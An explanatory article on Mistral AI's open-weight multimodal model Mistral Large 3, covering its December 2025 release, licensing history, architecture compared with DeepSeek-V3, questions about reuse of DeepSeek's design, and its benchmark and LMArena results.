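# Mistral Large 3: the open-weight multimodal model released in December 2025

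## The release of 2 December 2025

Mistral Large 3 is a large language model from the French company Mistral AI that takes text and images as input and responds in text. Mistral released it on 2 December 2025 along with nine much smaller models called Ministral 3. It put all ten online under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone, including businesses, download, modify and use them. According to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025), the model's page in the company's documentation, Mistral deprecated the model on 31 October 2026, which means that the company still documents it but directs new users to its successor, Mistral Large 4.

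### The company

Three French researchers, Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Mensch came from Google DeepMind and the other two from Meta. Mistral AI says in *Putting frontier AI in everyone's hands* that it was founded in response to large technology firms closing off their work around 2022. It sells models, developer tools and computing capacity, mostly to businesses and governments, and sends engineers to adapt models to customers' problems. Its customers include the bank BNP Paribas, the carmaker Stellantis and the French defence ministry. In September 2025 an investment from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, valued Mistral at €11.7 billion, the most of any AI startup in Europe, according to *France’s Mistral Debuts New Models to Keep Pace in AI Race*, a Bloomberg report reprinted in the Deccan Chronicle.

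Mistral also matters more to European technology policy than its size would suggest. The European Union and several of its governments want "digital sovereignty", meaning control over the AI systems and data their institutions rely on, and Mistral is the obvious domestic supplier. In July 2025 it launched "AI for Citizens", a programme for public services, and it lists the French employment agency among its partners. In *Words from the CEO*, his foreword to a policy playbook the company published in April 2026, Mensch warned that Europeans were growing "increasingly reliant on foreign dominance" in technology. Mistral has a commercial interest in that warning, since it sells a European alternative. The independence it offers is also partial. VentureBeat reported at the launch that Mistral's investors include several American venture funds and the American chipmaker Nvidia, and that the company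 regards itself as more a transatlantic collaboration than a purely European one.

### Some terms

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. Its parameters, also called weights, store what it has learned. They are numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The smallest Ministral model has about 3 billion parameters, and Large 3 has 675 billion. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so two counts are usually given, total and active. Large 3 has 41 billion active parameters.

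Mistral Large 3 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download and run its weights. The owner of a closed model, such as Google's Gemini 3, keeps the weights and sells access. Mistral calls the release "open source", as did much of the press, but "open-weight" is more accurate because "open source" traditionally means more than publishing the weights. Andreas Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index on the day of the release, accused the company of "open-washing" because it had published the weights but not the training data. He granted that the model filled a gap for high-performance European models.

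A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can handle at once, including both input and output. Large 3 has a context window of about 256,000 tokens, or a little under 200,000 English words at the usual estimate of three-quarters of a word per token.

Mistral Large 3 is multimodal, meaning that it can handle more than one kind of data. It takes in text and images, the only two kinds listed in Mistral AI's model card, *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*. The Euronews article *Mistral, Europe’s AI champion, releases new, smaller frontier models* (Davies, 2025) mistakenly says that the model can also take in audio and video.

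The last three terms describe stages of training, and Mistral's researchers set the stages out for the small models in *Ministral 3* (2026):

- A base model has been through pretraining only. It has learned to continue text, and if someone types a question it may well continue with more questions. Companies take base models as raw material for their own training.
- An instruct model has had further training to do what a user asks. Mistral first trained the Ministral base models on examples of instructions with good responses. Then each model wrote two answers to the same prompt, a separate model estimated which of the two a person would prefer, and the training pushed towards the preferred one.
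- A reasoning model works through long intermediate steps before it answers. Here Mistral went back to the base model instead of building on the instruct version. It trained on worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) on mathematics, code and visual problems, and afterwards on more general requests that another language model marked against a checklist. A round of preference training came last.

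Reasoning uses a lot of tokens. *Ministral 3* reports that during reinforcement learning, many answers reached the 32,000-token limit before they were finished, so the researchers raised it to 80,000. The extra length improved results on the hardest problems.

### What came out, and what did not

Large 3 came in two versions, base and instruct. Ministral 3 came in three sizes, with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and each size in all three versions, base, instruct and reasoning. That makes eleven sets of weights. (Press reports counted four models or ten, depending on whether they lumped the versions together.)

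Mistral trained Large 3 from scratch on about 3,000 Nvidia chips, but derived the Ministral models from an older 24-billion-parameter model, Mistral Small 3.1. The small models are therefore not cut-down copies of Large 3, although the shared "Mistral 3" name suggests they are and Davies described them more or less that way. The researchers removed the least important parts of Mistral Small 3.1 to get down to 14 billion parameters, then trained what was left to match the original's predictions. They cut that model down to 8 billion parameters, trained it against the same original, and repeated the process for the 3-billion version. *Ministral 3* reports that this took between 1 and 3 trillion tokens of training text, compared with the 36 trillion Alibaba used for its Qwen3 models. The two halves of the release share a name, a licence and a launch date, but test results for one don't show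 how well the other performs. VentureBeat reported that the smallest Ministral models, in compressed form, could run on a device with 4 gigabytes of video memory, whereas Large 3 needs a server.

Mistral AI released Large 3 without a reasoning version. In its announcement, *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025), the company wrote that one was "coming soon", and heise online's German report on the launch, *Mistral 3*, also told readers to expect it shortly. Mistral AI had just released three smaller reasoning models, and it reported in the announcement that the 14-billion-parameter one had scored 85 per cent on AIME 2025, a demanding American mathematics competition for school pupils. On Large 3's model card, the company listed first among the known limitations that it was not a dedicated reasoning model, and conceded that such models could outperform it where strict reasoning was needed.

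### The models before it

Mistral became known for its open-weight models. In December 2023 it released Mixtral 8x7B, also under Apache 2.0. Mixtral is a mixture of experts, a design in which each layer of the network holds several separate groups of parameters (the experts) and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Mixtral has eight experts per layer and uses two at a time, so although it has 46.7 billion parameters, it runs at the speed and cost of a model with 12.9 billion, according to Mistral AI's *Mixtral of experts* (2023). A larger Mixtral followed in April 2024 under the same license. Large 3 was the company's first mixture of experts since that series.

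By February 2024, Mistral AI's best model was no longer open. That month, eleven weeks after the first Mixtral, the company launched Mistral Large and sold access to it through its own platform and Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The launch post, *Au Large* (2024), placed a new mid-sized model between "our open-weight offering and our flagship model", which shows that the company now distinguished its flagship from its open-weight models. Only customers with sensitive uses could ask for the weights and run Mistral Large on their own machines. *Mistral Large 2 (Jul 2024)*, a page by the research group Epoch AI that compares the two generations, classes the first Mistral Large as closed.

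In July 2024, Mistral published the 123 billion weights of Mistral Large 2 under its own licence, which permitted research and non-commercial use. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Mistral Large 2*, noted that this was less open than Llama 3.1, which Meta had released the day before. A business that wanted to use Large 2 in a product had to pay Mistral, either for access or for a commercial licence.

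In 2025 the company moved further in that direction. On 7 May it released Mistral Medium 3 without publishing the weights, and priced it well below comparable American models. Paying customers could still host it on a machine with four or more graphics processors, which Willison (2025), in *Medium is the new large*, found more interesting than the price. Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.0* dates an update, Medium 3.1, to 12 August. The company's first reasoning models, released in June under the name Magistral, show the policy most clearly. According to Axios' *Mistral debuts its first reasoning models* (2025), Mistral gave away the small one, with 24 billion parameters, and kept the more powerful one proprietary. In the autumn of 2025, Mistral AI's *Model weights* still listed Mistral Small and the Mixtral models under Apache 2.0 and Mistral Large under the research licence.

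With Large 3, Mistral released what it called its "most capable model to date" to everyone on the same terms as its small models, for the first time since it began to sell a flagship. A firm could now build a product on the weights without asking or paying Mistral, and a rival cloud company could host the model and charge for it. Mistral gave up licence fees on its top model and presumably hoped to earn the money back on hosting and custom work; the announcement closes with an offer to train tailored versions for paying organisations. Mistral had hinted at the release nearly seven months earlier, in a line at the foot of the Medium 3 announcement that Willison spotted. There it mentioned "something 'large' over the next few weeks" and said that it was excited to "open" it.

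### The competition that week

An open flagship was new for Mistral, but other companies had already released them. The strongest open-weight models of late 2025 came mostly from Chinese companies, especially DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen. DeepSeek had released V3.2 one day before Mistral's launch, and The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model* noted that V3.2 clearly improved on its predecessor in several tests. Mistral's comparison with older DeepSeek models was therefore out of date on the day Mistral published it. Google had released its closed model Gemini 3 in November to much praise, and the Deccan Chronicle relayed a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had responded by declaring a "code red" to speed up work on ChatGPT.

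### How the founders explained it

Lample, the company's chief scientist, told VentureBeat that Large 3 trailed closed models. "It's a little bit behind," he said, "but I think what matters is that we are catching up fast." He attributed the narrowing gap to the growing number of people who contribute to open models. He gave no measurement in the interview of how fast the gap was closing, so his claim is best read as a statement of intent.

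His case against the Chinese models was more specific. He said Mistral had "focused much more on multilinguality" and had put text and images into a single model, whereas the top Chinese models handled only text and left images to separate systems. The company's press statement similarly said that most laboratories concentrate on their native language, while Mistral had trained Large 3 on a wide variety of languages. Large 2 had already covered thirteen, including Arabic and Hindi. A single model for text and images is more convenient to run, but Mistral AI acknowledged on the model card that Large 3 could lag behind models built mainly for vision.

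Most of what Lample said, though, was about small models. He told Semafor that "we managed to squeeze much more performance into a small number of parameters" (*French AI startup Mistral goes small with stronger AI models*, 2025). To VentureBeat he described customers who build a prototype on an expensive closed model, find it too slow and costly to deploy, and come back to Mistral a couple of months later. He said a small model, by which he meant one with 14 or 24 billion parameters, can do the job in more than 90 per cent of cases, especially after further training on the customer's own task. The figure is a seller's estimate based on his own customers, and he gave no breakdown. It is also an odd claim to make at the launch of a model with 675 billion parameters, because if Lample was right, most of Mistral's customers had little use for Large 3 and would do better with one of the nine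 smaller models released beside it.

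## How the model is built, compared with DeepSeek-V3

Large 3 closely follows the design of DeepSeek-V3, a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. Mistral halved the number of experts and doubled their size. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka concluded from the published files that the two architectures are otherwise exactly the same, but there are a few more differences, mostly small. It is easiest to see where they occur by following a single token through the network.

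### Attention and the cache

The model first looks up the token in a table with one row for every token in its vocabulary. The row is a vector, a list of 7,168 numbers, which then passes through 61 layers. Each layer uses attention to bring in information from earlier tokens, then applies a feed-forward step to this token alone. Both steps add their results to the vector. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a second large table to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and it uses those scores to pick the next token.

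In the attention step, the layer computes three shorter vectors from the token's vector: a query, a key and a value. The query represents what the token is looking for, and the key represents what it has to offer to others. The layer compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values:

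$$\text{output}_t = \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj}\, v_j, \qquad a_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

*t* is the position of the current token, *j* and *m* run over the tokens up to that point, and *d* is the length of a key. The function on the right is the softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that sum to 1. If a contract names a company in its first line and uses "it" for the company in the third, the query for "it" may match the key for the company's name well, and the value for the name then dominates the average. Every layer of Large 3 has 128 attention heads that do this in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values.

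The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same while the model writes, so it keeps them in memory, in the KV (key-value) cache, instead of computing them again for each new token. If each of the 128 heads kept a key and a value of 128 numbers each, a layer would store 32,768 numbers per token. At two bytes per number and 61 layers, that is about 4 megabytes per token. A full context window of 262,144 tokens would take about 1,050 gigabytes, which is more than the model's weights take at one byte each.

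Many open-weight models, including Mistral Small 3.1, reduce the size of the key-value cache with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Mistral Large 3 instead uses multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced in DeepSeek-V2. An MLA layer multiplies each token's vector by a matrix to compress it to 512 numbers, and caches only those. When a later token needs the keys and values, the layer multiplies the 512 numbers by further matrices to produce a key and a value for every head. This requires extra computation but makes the cache much smaller.

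The order of the tokens needs separate treatment. Like most current models, both of these mark a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in its query and key through an angle that grows with the position (rotary position embedding, or RoPE). A rotation that differs for every token doesn't combine well with a fixed compression matrix. MLA therefore leaves the rotation out of the compressed record and caches a short additional key that carries the position and serves all the heads. In DeepSeek-V3 this key has 64 numbers, according to Modular's *max.pipelines.architectures.deepseekV3_modulev3*, the documentation of a program that runs the model. So each layer stores 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token, and the cache comes to:

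- 576 numbers × 61 layers × 2 bytes = 70,272 bytes per token, or about 70 kilobytes;
- 70,272 bytes × 262,144 tokens = about 18.4 gigabytes for a full context window.

DeepSeek-V3's compressed cache is one fifty-seventh the size of the uncompressed cache. Raschka gives its size as 68.6 KiB (units of 1,024 bytes) per token. For Large 3, the specification site ApX lists a compressed record of 512 numbers and a cache of 69 KB per token. The 69 KB figure fits only if Large 3 also stores 64 positional numbers, as DeepSeek-V3 does, because without them the cache would be about 61 KiB.

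The same ApX page also lists 30.5 GB of cache for one user with a context of 8,000 tokens, but at 69 KB per token the cache needs only about 0.6 GB. The uncompressed cache would need exactly 30.5 GB for 8,192 tokens, so the site's hardware calculator apparently ignores MLA. Storing each number in one byte halves the cache, to about 9 GB for a full window. Red Hat (2025), the IBM-owned software company that helped Mistral compress the model, does this in its suggested launch command.

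DeepSeek tested whether the compression makes the model worse when it developed V2. Raschka reports that grouped-query attention did worse in those tests than ordinary attention with separate keys and values for every head, while MLA did slightly better. Elsewhere in the same article he says, more cautiously, that MLA is on par with ordinary attention when the designers choose the settings well. Either reading is enough to explain why Mistral would want MLA for a model with a long context window. Mistral was evidently satisfied with it, since Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists MLA in both Mistral Small 4, from March 2026, and Large 4.

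### The router and the experts

An ordinary feed-forward step widens the token's vector, applies a simple non-linear function, and narrows the vector back to its original length. These steps hold a large share of the parameters in any language model. A mixture of experts replaces the single feed-forward block with many blocks of the same kind. Raschka says the appeal is that the model can store much more knowledge with little extra computation per token.

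Each expert in Large 3 consists of three matrices:

$$E(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

The "gate" and "up" matrices each turn the vector *x* from 7,168 numbers into 4,096. The expert applies SiLU to the gate numbers, a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. It then multiplies each "up" number by the matching gate result (the circled dot), and the "down" matrix turns the products back into 7,168 numbers. The three matrices of 7,168 by 4,096 give each expert about 88 million parameters, and a layer has 128 such experts.

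The router is tiny by comparison. For each expert *i* it has one learned vector *w*, also of 7,168 numbers, and it measures how well the token's vector matches it. A softmax over all 128 matches gives each expert a score:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(w_i \cdot x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{128} \exp(w_j \cdot x)}$$

The layer keeps the four experts with the highest scores, runs only those, and adds up their outputs:

$$y = S(x) + \sum_{i \in \text{top 4}} g_i\, E_i(x)$$

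The weight *g* of each chosen expert comes from its score. Many models rescale the weights to add up to 1, so scores of 0.20, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04 would become weights of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. Red Hat's description of Large 3 covers the softmax and the choice of four experts, but not whether Mistral rescales the weights. The other 124 experts are not used for this token. The model chooses experts separately for each token and in each layer, so the next token may go to four different ones.

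The name "expert" is a bit misleading, because nobody assigns the experts subjects such as law or chemistry. The router and the experts are trained together, and any specialisation that results is often hard to describe.

*S* in the formula is the shared expert, which processes every token regardless of routing. Raschka traces the idea to the 2022 paper DeepSpeed-MoE, which found that models with a shared expert performed better overall than models without one. His explanation is that a shared expert can learn common patterns, so the other experts don't each have to learn them and have more room to specialise. That seems plausible, but a shared expert can't be essential, since Qwen3 and MiniMax-M2 are strong models without one.

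DeepSeek-V3 has the same kind of layer but a different router. It passes each expert's match score through a sigmoid, a function that maps each number to the range from 0 to 1 independently of the others. Several experts can therefore score highly at once, unlike with a softmax, where a higher score for one expert lowers the rest. DeepSeek-V3 also adds a small correction to each score, used only for choosing experts, to steer tokens away from overloaded ones. It divides its 256 experts into eight groups, picks the best four groups, and chooses eight experts from those. It then rescales the chosen experts' weights to sum to 1 and multiplies them by 2.5.

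### Half as many experts, each twice as large

The table compares the main sizes of the two models. The DeepSeek figures come from Modular's documentation and from DeepSeek-R1's configuration file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing model weights. R1 is a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, with the same architecture. The Large 3 figures come from ApX.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|
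| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Width (numbers per token) | 7,168 | 7,168 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 128 |
| Compressed cache record, per layer | 512 | 512 |
| Routed experts per layer | 256 | 128 |
| Routed experts used per token | 8 | 4 |
| Shared experts per layer | 1 | 1 |
| Inner width of an expert | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Inner width of a dense layer | 18,432 | 16,384 |
| Vocabulary (tokens) | 129,280 | 131,072 |

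Both models have 61 layers, a width of 7,168 and a cache record of 512, and it is unlikely that two companies settled on all three numbers independently. The developers of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, also treated the models as closely related. They built part of their support for Large 3 directly on their code for DeepSeek's models, with a list that translates Mistral's names for the weights into the names used in that code.

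Raschka's "exactly the same" still goes a little too far. Red Hat's *About Mistral 3 large language models* describes Large 3 as a DeepSeek-V3-style design with fewer, larger experts, and names two further distinctions, the softmax router and a method for handling long texts that Mistral took from Meta's Llama 4. (The table adds the narrower dense layers, which are layers with one ordinary feed-forward block instead of experts.)

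When softmax attention is applied to a very long text, the weights are spread over hundreds of thousands of tokens, so even an important token may get a small share. The Llama 4 method counters this by multiplying the query by a factor that grows slowly with position, which widens the differences between the scores and concentrates the weights again. The factor is 1 + β ln(1 + ⌊*t*/*L*⌋), where *t* is the position and the brackets mean rounding down. The configuration file of a related Mistral model, also on Hugging Face, sets β = 0.1 and *L* = 8,192. With those settings, the factor stays at 1 for the first 8,192 tokens and rises to about 1.35 by the end of a 262,144-token window.

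Mistral Large 3 has fewer, larger experts than DeepSeek-V3, so it can combine them in fewer ways. In each layer, Large 3 can choose four experts out of 128 in about 10.7 million ways, while DeepSeek-V3 can choose eight out of 256 in about 410 trillion ways, or somewhat fewer once the rule about groups applies. The total number of expert parameters is the same, since Large 3 has half as many experts at double the size, and the chosen experts also do the same amount of computation. Mistral AI calls the design "granular" on the model card, which is fair compared with Mixtral, where the router had only 28 possible pairs to choose from, but the design is coarser than DeepSeek-V3's.

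The likely benefit is speed. Graphics processors handle a few large multiplications more efficiently than many small ones, and when the experts sit on different chips, each token has to be sent to four experts instead of eight. Meta had gone further in the same direction with Llama 4 Maverick, which uses two experts per token with an inner width of 8,192. NVIDIA, which adapted its software to Large 3, reported that its method of spreading experts over 72 linked chips still worked well even though Large 3 has half as many experts per layer as DeepSeek-R1. But NVIDIA was evaluating its software and didn't compare versions of Large 3 with small and large experts, so its result doesn't show whether larger experts make the model faster.

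No one can tell from the finished models which choice gives better answers, because Mistral and DeepSeek also trained on different data with different methods. Raschka makes the general point that architectures differ in so many small ways that the effect of any one difference is hard to isolate.

### Where the 675 billion parameters are

In its announcement, Mistral lists Large 3 at 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active. On the model card, it also splits the model into a language model with 673 billion parameters, of which 39 billion are active, and a vision encoder with 2.5 billion, which handles images. These add up to 675.5 billion total and 41.5 billion active parameters, which Mistral rounded down. The 41 billion figure is slightly misleading for text-only input, because the vision encoder is not used and the model uses 39 billion parameters per token.

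Nearly all of the 673 billion sit in the experts. With three matrices per expert, the sum is:

3 × 7,168 × 4,096 × 128 experts × 58 layers ≈ 654 billion

The sum uses 58 layers rather than 61 because the first three layers of DeepSeek-V3 are ordinary dense blocks. ApX doesn't list the number of dense layers in Large 3, and its page has a few errors (it calls the attention "Multi-Layer Attention", for instance), but the model's total size can be used to check the figure. Changing one dense layer to an expert layer, or the reverse, would change the total by about 11 billion parameters. If the rest of the model adds up to roughly 19 billion, the number of expert layers has to be 58.

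The parameter count does add up. The next table gives the size of each part in billions of parameters, calculated from the sizes above and assuming that Large 3's attention matrices have the same shapes as DeepSeek's.

| Part | DeepSeek-V3, total | DeepSeek-V3, active | Large 3, total | Large 3, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 653.9 | 20.4 | 653.9 | 20.4 |
| Shared experts | 2.6 | 2.6 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
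| Dense blocks (3 layers) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Attention | 11.4 | 11.4 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Vocabulary tables | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Routers | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sum before rounding the parts | 671.0 | 36.6 | 673.4 | 39.0 |

The active columns include the output vocabulary table but not the input one, because the model multiplies by the whole output table for each token but uses only one row of the input table. The sums then match the published figures of 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters for DeepSeek-V3, and 673 billion total and 39 billion active for Large 3.

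Large 3 is bigger than DeepSeek-V3 because Mistral doubled the size of the one shared expert in each layer. It doubled the size of the other experts too, but halved their number from 256 to 128, so their total size stayed the same. The larger shared experts add 2.6 billion parameters, all of them active for every token, while the slimmer dense blocks and smaller routers remove about 0.2 billion. With shared experts of the old size, Large 3 would have 671 billion parameters in total and about 36 billion active, which doesn't match the figures Mistral published.

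Five experts process each token in Large 3, and one of them, the shared expert, is the same for every token. In DeepSeek-V3 the shared expert is one of nine, so it does a smaller share of the expert computation than in Large 3. Mistral hasn't explained whether it wanted this difference or just accepted it as a side effect of a simple design.

### How an image becomes input

The language model works only with vectors of 7,168 numbers, so the vision encoder turns each image into vectors of that length. It first cuts the image into square patches, which are 14 by 14 pixels in the related Mistral model mentioned above. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a patch of that size is a list of 588 numbers. The encoder multiplies this list by a matrix to get the patch's first vector.

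The vectors then go through the encoder's own layers, which work much like those of the language model, with attention followed by a feed-forward step. The main difference is that each patch can draw on every other patch, because an image has no "earlier" or "later". For example, a brown patch could be fur, wood or soil, and the encoder can use the surrounding patches to distinguish them. By the last layer, each vector reflects both what is in the patch and how it relates to the rest of the image.

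These vectors are the wrong length for the language model. In the related model they have 1,024 numbers. A small projection network learns during training to turn each one into a vector of the right length that the language model can use. The projected vectors replace the image in the prompt sequence and go through the 61 layers as any word does, with the same attention, cache and experts. The model can't produce images, because its output table contains only text tokens.

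Images can take up a lot of the context window. A 700 by 700 pixel photo makes 50 × 50 = 2,500 patches. The largest size that the related model's encoder is set up for, 1,540 by 1,540, makes 12,100. Designers often merge neighbouring patches before the projection to save space. Mistral AI advises users to keep images close to square and to crop very thin or wide ones.

The encoder in Large 3 is unusually big for Mistral. It is roughly six times as large as the related model's encoder, which has 24 layers and about 0.4 billion parameters, based on the sizes in its configuration file. The encoder is also the only major part of Large 3 that DeepSeek-V3 lacks. Even V3.2, DeepSeek's newest flagship at the time, read only text.

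### Whether Mistral copied DeepSeek

The architecture doesn't show that Mistral put its own name on a Chinese model. An architecture specifies how many layers a model has and what each one computes, whereas what the model has learned is in its weights. Two companies can use the same architecture and end up with models with different knowledge and behavior.

Mistral used DeepSeek's architecture and does not credit DeepSeek on the model card. This is a little awkward for a company that markets itself on European independence, but reusing published designs is normal in the field. DeepSeek had published its design for others to use, and the Chinese company Moonshot had already adopted it for Kimi K2, enlarging it to a trillion parameters. Others have since adopted MLA, including the Indian company Sarvam, for a model with 105 billion parameters. DeepSeek's own model also builds on earlier work,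 as the history of the shared expert shows. Raschka saw no reason to object to Mistral's choice. He considers the architecture solid, asks why anyone should change what works, and thinks that much of the difference between models now comes from how companies train them.

Mistral AI says on the model card that it trained Large 3 "from the ground up" on 3,000 H200s, Nvidia's Hopper-generation data-centre chips. If true, this means Mistral did not start from DeepSeek's weights. Nvidia confirms that Mistral used Hopper chips, but does not confirm the number. Neither company says how long the training took, and Mistral published no technical report at the launch.

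Raschka's evidence for the company's account that it trained the model from scratch is the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number. Mistral uses its own, with a vocabulary of 131,072 entries against DeepSeek's 129,280. Row 5,000 of the input table in DeepSeek's weights represents token 5,000 in DeepSeek's vocabulary, but under Mistral's numbering the same row would stand for an unrelated piece of text. A company that started from DeepSeek's weights would normally keep the tokenizer, because replacing it means relearning the input and output vocabulary tables and then adjusting the layers between them. Raschka therefore calls training from scratch likely, though not certain, since developers have replaced the tokenizers of existing models before.

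The difference in expert count is only weak evidence that Mistral did not reuse DeepSeek's weights, because 256 experts can be merged into 128. Two experts placed side by side form one expert of double width, whose output is exactly the sum of the two, so merging them all in pairs would lose no parameters. Mistral would then have had to train a new router for the merged experts, double the shared expert, trim the dense blocks and swap the tokenizer, all to disguise a model that DeepSeek gives away. With 3,000 H200s available, Mistral had little apparent reason to do this.

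Both companies have published their weights, so outsiders can check whether Mistral started from DeepSeek's. The attention matrices appear to have the same shapes in both models, so anyone with enough disk space can compare them directly. If Mistral had started from DeepSeek's weights, traces of them should have survived further training, whereas two models that started from different random weights should show no such resemblance.

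A comparison of that sort can't rule out distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Mistral does this openly within its own family, as with the Ministral models. *European OpenAI Faces Backlash Over Alleged DeepSeek Distillation and Fabrication*, a reposted commentary, relays the accusation that Mistral has also distilled DeepSeek's models, along with some internet users' view that distillation is a reasonable way to avoid repeating existing work. The commentator replied that efficiency doesn't excuse failing to credit sources honestly, and noted that Mistral had not yet responded officially. This second-hand account of an online dispute is far too little evidence to establish anything about Large 3 in particular.

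Mistral's statement that it trained the model from scratch doesn't settle whether the training data included text written by DeepSeek's models. A model that starts from random weights can still learn from such text. The separate tokenizer doesn't settle it either, since any tokenizer can process that text. Even a clear similarity in style between the two models would be ambiguous, because the web now contains a great deal of AI-written text, and a company that trains on web pages takes in some of it unintentionally. The training data would be better evidence, but NVIDIA's documentation page for the model, *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, lists every entry about the data as "Undisclosed", including the type of data and how Mistral collected and labelled it.

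## How well it performed at launch and since

At launch, Mistral compared Large 3 with two open-weight models of similar size, DeepSeek V3.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2. The company claimed "parity with the best instruction-tuned open-weight models" on general prompts, and the best results in conversations in languages other than English and Chinese. Visitors to a public voting site rated Large 3 almost level with DeepSeek's newest model. Test results from 2026 were much worse, partly because newer models had overtaken it and partly because most strong models could by then reason at length before answering.

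### The company's own figures

Mistral published one chart for base models and another for instruct models. Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026), in *Language Equality has a Price*, gathered the scores that the makers of eight models had published for themselves. They list four for Large 3:

| Test | What the model has to do | Score (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions on 57 school and university subjects | 85.5 |
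| GPQA Diamond | Answer 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists to be hard to look up | 43.9 |
| SimpleQA | Answer short factual questions from memory | 23.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | Write programs for competition problems, which a computer then runs on hidden test cases | 34.4 |

Mistral Large 3's GPQA score of 43.9 per cent looks very poor. Each question has four options, so answering a quarter of the questions correctly and picking at random on the rest would give almost the same score. In the same list, Google's much smaller Gemma 4 scores 82.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scores 92.8.

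FlowHunt, a company that sells AI automation software, lists a GPQA score of 68.0 per cent for Large 3 from an independent tester, 24 points above the other reported score of 43.9. With 198 questions, luck can move a score by only about seven points either way, so the gap probably comes from how the model was tested. Hakimov and colleagues label the LiveCodeBench result "no CoT" (no chain of thought), which means that the model had to write its program without first working through the problem. Testers usually treat base models this way, and the GPQA score of 43.9 most likely comes from Mistral's chart of base models. If so, it is a reasonable measure of what the model learned in pretraining, but a misleading guide to the performance a user gets. Hakimov and colleagues warn that each maker used its own testing protocol.

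Mistral compared Large 3 with a narrow set of rivals. Mistral AI wrote on the model card that it had chosen "similar sized models", which excludes Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss because both are much smaller. Yet Microsoft's Azure catalogue entry for Large 3, which lists Mistral AI as the provider, includes both among the leading open models, alongside DeepSeek and Kimi. Mistral also left out every closed model and Kimi K2 Thinking, the reasoning version that Moonshot had released less than a month before. Its omission of DeepSeek V3.2 is easier to excuse, since that model had been released only a day earlier.

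### The votes on LMArena

Mistral's other evidence came from LMArena, a public website where people compare anonymous models. A visitor types a prompt, two models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

LMArena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from the results of paired contests. It assumes that each model has a single strength *R*, and that the chance of model A winning a vote against model B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

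$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

The site then looks for the ratings that make all the votes it has collected as probable as possible, by maximising the sum of the logarithms of these chances:

$$\max_R \; \sum_{\text{votes}} \log P(\text{winner beats loser})$$

The ratings of two models can be compared even if the two have rarely been matched directly, because both have been matched against many of the same models. The number 400 only sets the scale, which is the same one used in chess. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64 per cent of votes, and a lead of 400 to 91 per cent. Voters tend to prefer long answers with headings and lists, so LMArena also adds terms for length and formatting to try to keep that preference out of the ratings.

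Large 3 entered the list second among open non-reasoning models and sixth among all open models. Its rating was 1418, against 1423 for DeepSeek V3.2. Put into the formula, the five points give:

$$P(\text{V3.2 beats Large 3}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-5/400}} \approx 0.507$$

V3.2 should therefore win about 50.7 per cent of votes between the two, which is practically a tie. The site would need about 18,500 votes between these two models alone to distinguish that from an even split with the usual 95 per cent confidence. The exact ranks also mean little, since models several places apart can differ by only a few points.

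The result was still good for Mistral. Ordinary users had rated Large 3 as highly as a strong Chinese model, on prompts Mistral hadn't chosen. But a vote records only which answer someone liked, and few visitors check whether a proof is valid or a program runs. Hakimov and colleagues add that researchers can't control what people ask in this kind of test, and that nobody can repeat it. They also found that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra came third of nine models on tests of rule-following and problem-solving in English, but 91st on LMArena. Large 3, by contrast, may have been more popular than its abilities justified.

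### Artificial Analysis's index

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on every model and combines the results into one score, the Intelligence Index. It replaces the tests as models get better at them. Version 4.0, from the beginning of 2026, averaged ten tests, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led it with 51, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. VentureBeat reported that the best models had scored 73 on the previous version. Artificial Analysis had deliberately made the tests harder to give the top models room to improve again.

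Large 3 scored 23 on this harder scale, according to a post about the newer Mistral Small 4 on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange OKX. GPT-5.2, released the same month as Large 3, scored more than twice as high.

The comparison with Mistral's own models is more damaging. About three and a half months after launch, Large 3 was still Mistral's largest model but no longer its best on this index. Small 4 scored 27 in its reasoning mode, although it has 119 billion parameters to Large 3's 675 billion and uses only 6.5 billion per token. Magistral Medium 1.2, a closed Mistral reasoning model, also scored 27.

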